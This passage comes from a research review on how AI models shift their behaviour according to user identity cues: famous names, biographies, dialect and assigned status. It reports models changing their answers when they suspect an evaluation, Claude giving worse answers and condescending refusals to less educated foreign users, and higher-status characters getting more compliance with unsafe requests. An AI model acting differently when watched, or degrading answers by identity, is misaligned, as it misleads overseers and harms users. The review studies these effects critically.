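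The two cues worked differently, though. For some of the invented testers, Claude mentioned a possible evaluation in its reasoning in 48 per cent of responses. With reasoning switched off, the shift from the job description shrank to 1.7 points, 45 per cent of its original size, while the shift from famous names kept 80 to 83 per cent of its size. A sentence about testing Claude indicates the user's expertise but also suggests that the conversation may be a test. A name alone mostly avoids this confound.

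### Twenty-four models and a full replication

The researchers tested 24 models from six families on the dilemmas and the grading to see whether the effect was specific to Claude. They compared the Askell identity with two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary Gmail users, using 200 items per task. Confidence was lower with the Askell identity than with the Gmail users in 22 of the 24 models. Grades were lower in 21 or 22, depending on whether the prompt quoted the reply or presented it as the model's own earlier turn.

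After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the 24 models, the drop in confidence was significant in 16 models, and the two drops in grades were significant in 13 and 12. No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction, which would be very surprising if these results were due to chance.

This is strong evidence about one name but weaker evidence about famous researchers in general, and the baseline is only two Gmail names. In the main experiment, the lasting differences between ordinary users had a standard deviation of 0.44 points. If other models are similar, comparing one person with the average of two others has an error of about 0.44 × √1.5, or 0.54 points, which extra items can't reduce. A half-point shift in one model could therefore come from the choice of the two Gmail names.

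Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment, apart from the estimates of hard exam questions, on GLM-5.2, a model from a Chinese company. The names of famous AI people lowered its confidence by 1.4 to 1.6 points, much as with Claude, and lowered its grades by 0.05 to 0.08. Safety researchers and their twins again took eight of the top ten places, but the individuals were different. Yudkowsky's name had the largest overall effect, and Askell's ranked 45th.

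"Angel Diaz", an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, ranked second with GLM-5.2 and 37th with Claude. GLM-5.2 couldn't have recognised an invented person, so the employer or something else about the combination must have mattered. Unlike Claude, GLM-5.2 showed no significant shifts in suspicion for particular people. The researchers also replaced Claude Code with a plain system prompt when testing GLM-5.2, so they can't attribute the differences to the model alone.

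The replication supports the general claim that models respond differently to prominent people in AI, but each model would need its own list of who gets special treatment. It also suggests that the 24-model comparison understates the effect in some model families, because Askell's name may not be the one they react to most.

These results don't show how often a user's identity affects a model's work, because the researchers piloted several tasks and expanded only those with a detectable effect. They also chose the Claude models with some of the largest effects. The tasks they dropped, such as judging whether a transcript showed a model cheating on its objective, tended to be clear-cut, and the model already did them almost perfectly.

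### Salary advice and book suggestions

Also in August 2026, one experimenter informally tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 with the sort of cues that ordinary users give. In stories the models wrote, a character named José earned about $42,000 a year and one named Wei about $111,000. But when users named José and Wei asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for both. Saying "I am a woman" changed the advice, but signing the same request with a woman's name did not.

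One test developed two user personas over several turns. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating a flat. Both then asked the same salary question, and the experimenter asked the model to guess their incomes only after it had answered. Gemini estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, but it had recommended salaries of about $147,500 and $145,000 respectively, a difference of under 2 per cent. Claude showed a similar pattern, and GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income.

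Book suggestions included more romance when the request had a smiling emoji, "hii" and two exclamation marks, and more science fiction and thrillers when the same request was written bluntly. Travel suggestions emphasised safety and wellness more for users who seemed feminine, and included more surfing and nightlife for users who seemed masculine.

The experimenter admits that the two book requests differed in more than gender, because emojis also suggest a whimsical mood, and someone in that mood might well prefer a romantic comedy. A cleaner test would try both a man's and a woman's name on each version of the request, cheerful and blunt. The models did describe the cheerful user as probably a woman, but only when asked after the recommendation, and the list of romances already in the conversation could have affected the guess.

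The medical test also used a very small sample of 40 replies about chest symptoms, spread over at least six names, or about seven replies per name. Every reply told the user to get the symptoms checked. But if a model dismissed the symptoms in a quarter of its replies to one name, a sample of seven would still contain no dismissals 13 per cent of the time. Chest symptoms are also a poor test case, because nearly any model will give everyone the same advice.

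The experimenter suggests that models avoid using their assumptions where doing so would look like discrimination and apply them where it would look like personalisation. The results fit this idea, but the tasks also differed in other ways. The salary question asked for a figure and used a history of several turns as the cue, while the book question was open-ended and used a change of style. Testing the idea would require the same cue and answer format for both kinds of question.

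Tests of speech models give some independent support for the contrast between a name and a statement. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that these models could tell a speaker's gender from the voice with high accuracy, but reliably adapted their answers to it only when the prompt stated it.

### Principals and teachers

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026), a paper from July's ACL conference on language processing, varied assigned roles, whereas the experiments so far varied the user. Six models generated conversations between people of different rank, using 14 pairs of roles such as principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. Human raters saw a difference in status in 96.5 per cent of the pairs, a useful check that the cue conveyed what was intended.

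In one experiment, one character tried to persuade the other, using opening arguments from an existing collection of dialogues. The persuader had higher status in some conversations and lower status in others. Another experiment replaced the arguments with a request that a model should refuse. GPT-5 judged whether the persuasion worked in the first experiment and whether the other character complied in the second.

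In every model, higher-status characters persuaded the other character more often, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points, and got compliance with the unsafe request more often, by 2.0 to 3.7 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the persuasion rate rose from 20.5 to 26.6 per cent and the compliance rate from 7.0 to 9.0 per cent.

Part of the gap may come from the listener. Each principal tries to persuade a teacher, and vice versa, so if the models write teachers as more agreeable, the same gap would appear whoever was doing the persuading. Conversations between two principals or two teachers would test this. The researchers generated such conversations for a separate measure of speaking style, but they don't report persuasion rates for them.

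The judge is a bigger problem because it read the entire conversation, so it could see who had the higher rank, and because it was GPT-5, one of the six models under test. For each experiment, people checked 50 conversations from each of three models and reported whether they agreed with the judge. Agreement averaged 80 per cent in one experiment and 83 per cent in the other after the researchers merged partial and full compliance (or persuasion). On the original three labels, it was only about two-thirds.

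For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge agreed with the raters on 84 per cent of the conversations, so by their standard it was wrong about 16 per cent. It had labelled only about 8 per cent of Llama's conversations as compliant. Even if all those labels were wrong, it must have missed compliance in at least another 8 per cent. If the checked conversations were typical, the true rate could be from 8 to 24 per cent, a range much wider than the reported 2-point gap between the arms. The paper doesn't report agreement separately for each status, which readers would need to assess that gap.

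Some figures are also inconsistent. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the compliance gap is 3.4 points in one table and 1.8 in another. The effect is in the same direction in all six models, but the tests used the same roles and the same judge, so the results are not six independent confirmations.

In collaborative conversations, words such as "I" and "me" made up 2.3 per cent of the words used by GPT-4.1's lower-status characters, compared with 1.7 per cent for the higher-status ones. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. A program counted the pronouns, so the result doesn't depend on a judge. This is the best-supported finding in the paper, though it concerns style and not safety.

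Vijjini and colleagues also tried to remove the effects by telling GPT-5 to show no authority bias. The gap in persuasion rates fell from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2, but the characters also became almost impossible to persuade. The success rate fell from 18.2 to 1.8 per cent for higher-status characters and from 15.7 to 1.6 per cent for lower-status ones, so the higher-status characters were still about an eighth more successful.

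### User biographies and the models of 2024

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their study of user biographies at the AAAI conference in 2026, but they tested models from 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They asked 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions, and included a control with no biography. To isolate the effect of education, they wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and other details. The table gives the percentage of science questions answered correctly.

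| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell by 26 points for the less educated user from Iran, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama's scores are harder to interpret because they fell with every biography, and the more educated American user got worse answers than the less educated one. The added text itself may have lowered Llama's scores, and a placebo biography would have tested this.

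The wording of the biography also mattered. With biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students, Llama answered 89 to 91 per cent of the questions correctly for educated users from the United States, Iran and China. For the educated American, this is 22 points higher than the figure in the table. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic difference between real and generated biographies, but for this model the difference is larger than almost any effect of education.

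The study compared each score with the control using a chi-square test, which doesn't account for both arms having the same questions, and marked any result with p < 0.1. Chance alone would produce about ten such results across the 96 comparisons in the three main tables, but it could not produce a drop of 26 points.

Refusals follow the same pattern as accuracy. Claude refused 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent without a biography and 3.0 per cent for less educated Americans. Less education alone therefore didn't raise the refusal rate. About 44 per cent of refusals to less educated users overall were condescending. If that share was the same for both groups, condescending refusals made up about 5 per cent of all replies to the foreign users and just over 1 per cent of those to the Americans.

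Some of this language suggests that Claude may sometimes have taken the biography as a role to play, rather than as a description of the user. The biographies were in the first person, and the prompt didn't identify whose they were. One reply included the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English", and others were written entirely in mock dialect. A model that plays an uneducated person might also give wrong answers on purpose. In other replies, Claude clearly treated the biography as the user's. In one, it declined to guess because of "the background you shared". Labelling the biography as a user profile would have separated role-play from a response to the user's background.

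Newer studies extend the design. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares stated profiles with dialect and uses open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) uses real questions from an eating disorder forum, with and without a short biography. Both changes make the prompts more like those of actual users.

### Where the results agree and conflict

Explicit statements tend to have more effect than hints. Weeber and colleagues found this when they compared stated attributes with names, and the results from the August tests and the speech models are consistent with this. Email addresses of well-known people are a partial exception, because they state no attribute but can still shift a model's answers by several points.

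Personas mostly have small average effects on large recent models. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), demographic personas changed the accuracy of leading models by at most 0.8 points. Accuracy changed more in smaller models, rising in some and falling in others. Ten personas raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 10.4 points on average and lowered that of AfriqueQwen 14B by about five or six. The best persona for Llama, a professor, added 12.8 points, so most of the gain came with having any persona at all.

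However, small models don't always react strongly. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) replaced the entire demographic identity in prompts to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that its predictions of people's opinions hardly changed. On one question, where the real gap between two age groups was 11 points, the prediction moved by 1.7 points. This experiment measured the probabilities of multiple-choice letters, while the Igbo study went beyond multiple choice. The tasks were also different. Either difference could explain the conflicting results better than model size does.

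The salary results differ less than they appear to. The August experimenter saw almost no movement in salary advice, but the gaps that Tonneau and colleagues measured with millions of prompts were also small, and most would look like no change in an informal test. The stereotype rates in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* are also too low to show up in a sample of 40.

Findings on education conflict more substantially. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found large effects of low education in some groups, but *Framing the Narrative*, which also used biographies, found that education changed the refusal rates of two Llama models by only 2 to 6 points. The user's ideology and race changed them by 8 to 17 points. The questions in *Framing the Narrative* were political, so the user's ideology was clearly relevant to them, as it would not be to a science exam.

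The topics also affected the models differently. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72 per cent of requests about abortion but only 4.5 per cent of those about Gaza, a topic on which the Llama models refused often. Two tests with the same cue and the same model could therefore produce very different refusal rates just because one had more requests about abortion.

Studies also differ on how often models mention the user's identity when they reason. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave models programming problems with demographic cues and found references to the user's nationality in 30.2 per cent of the sections labelled as thoughts, far more than the 0.84 per cent in the Transluce study. Only 8.6 per cent of the final responses had such a reference, although greetings that the study counts as demographic markers rose from 19.2 to 65.4 per cent. The two studies used different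 cues, and the 2026 paper examined written sections of thoughts, while the Transluce study examined summaries of hidden reasoning. Neither figure measures whether the user got worse code. A greeting in the user's language may be welcome, and a model can write worse code for someone without mentioning their identity.
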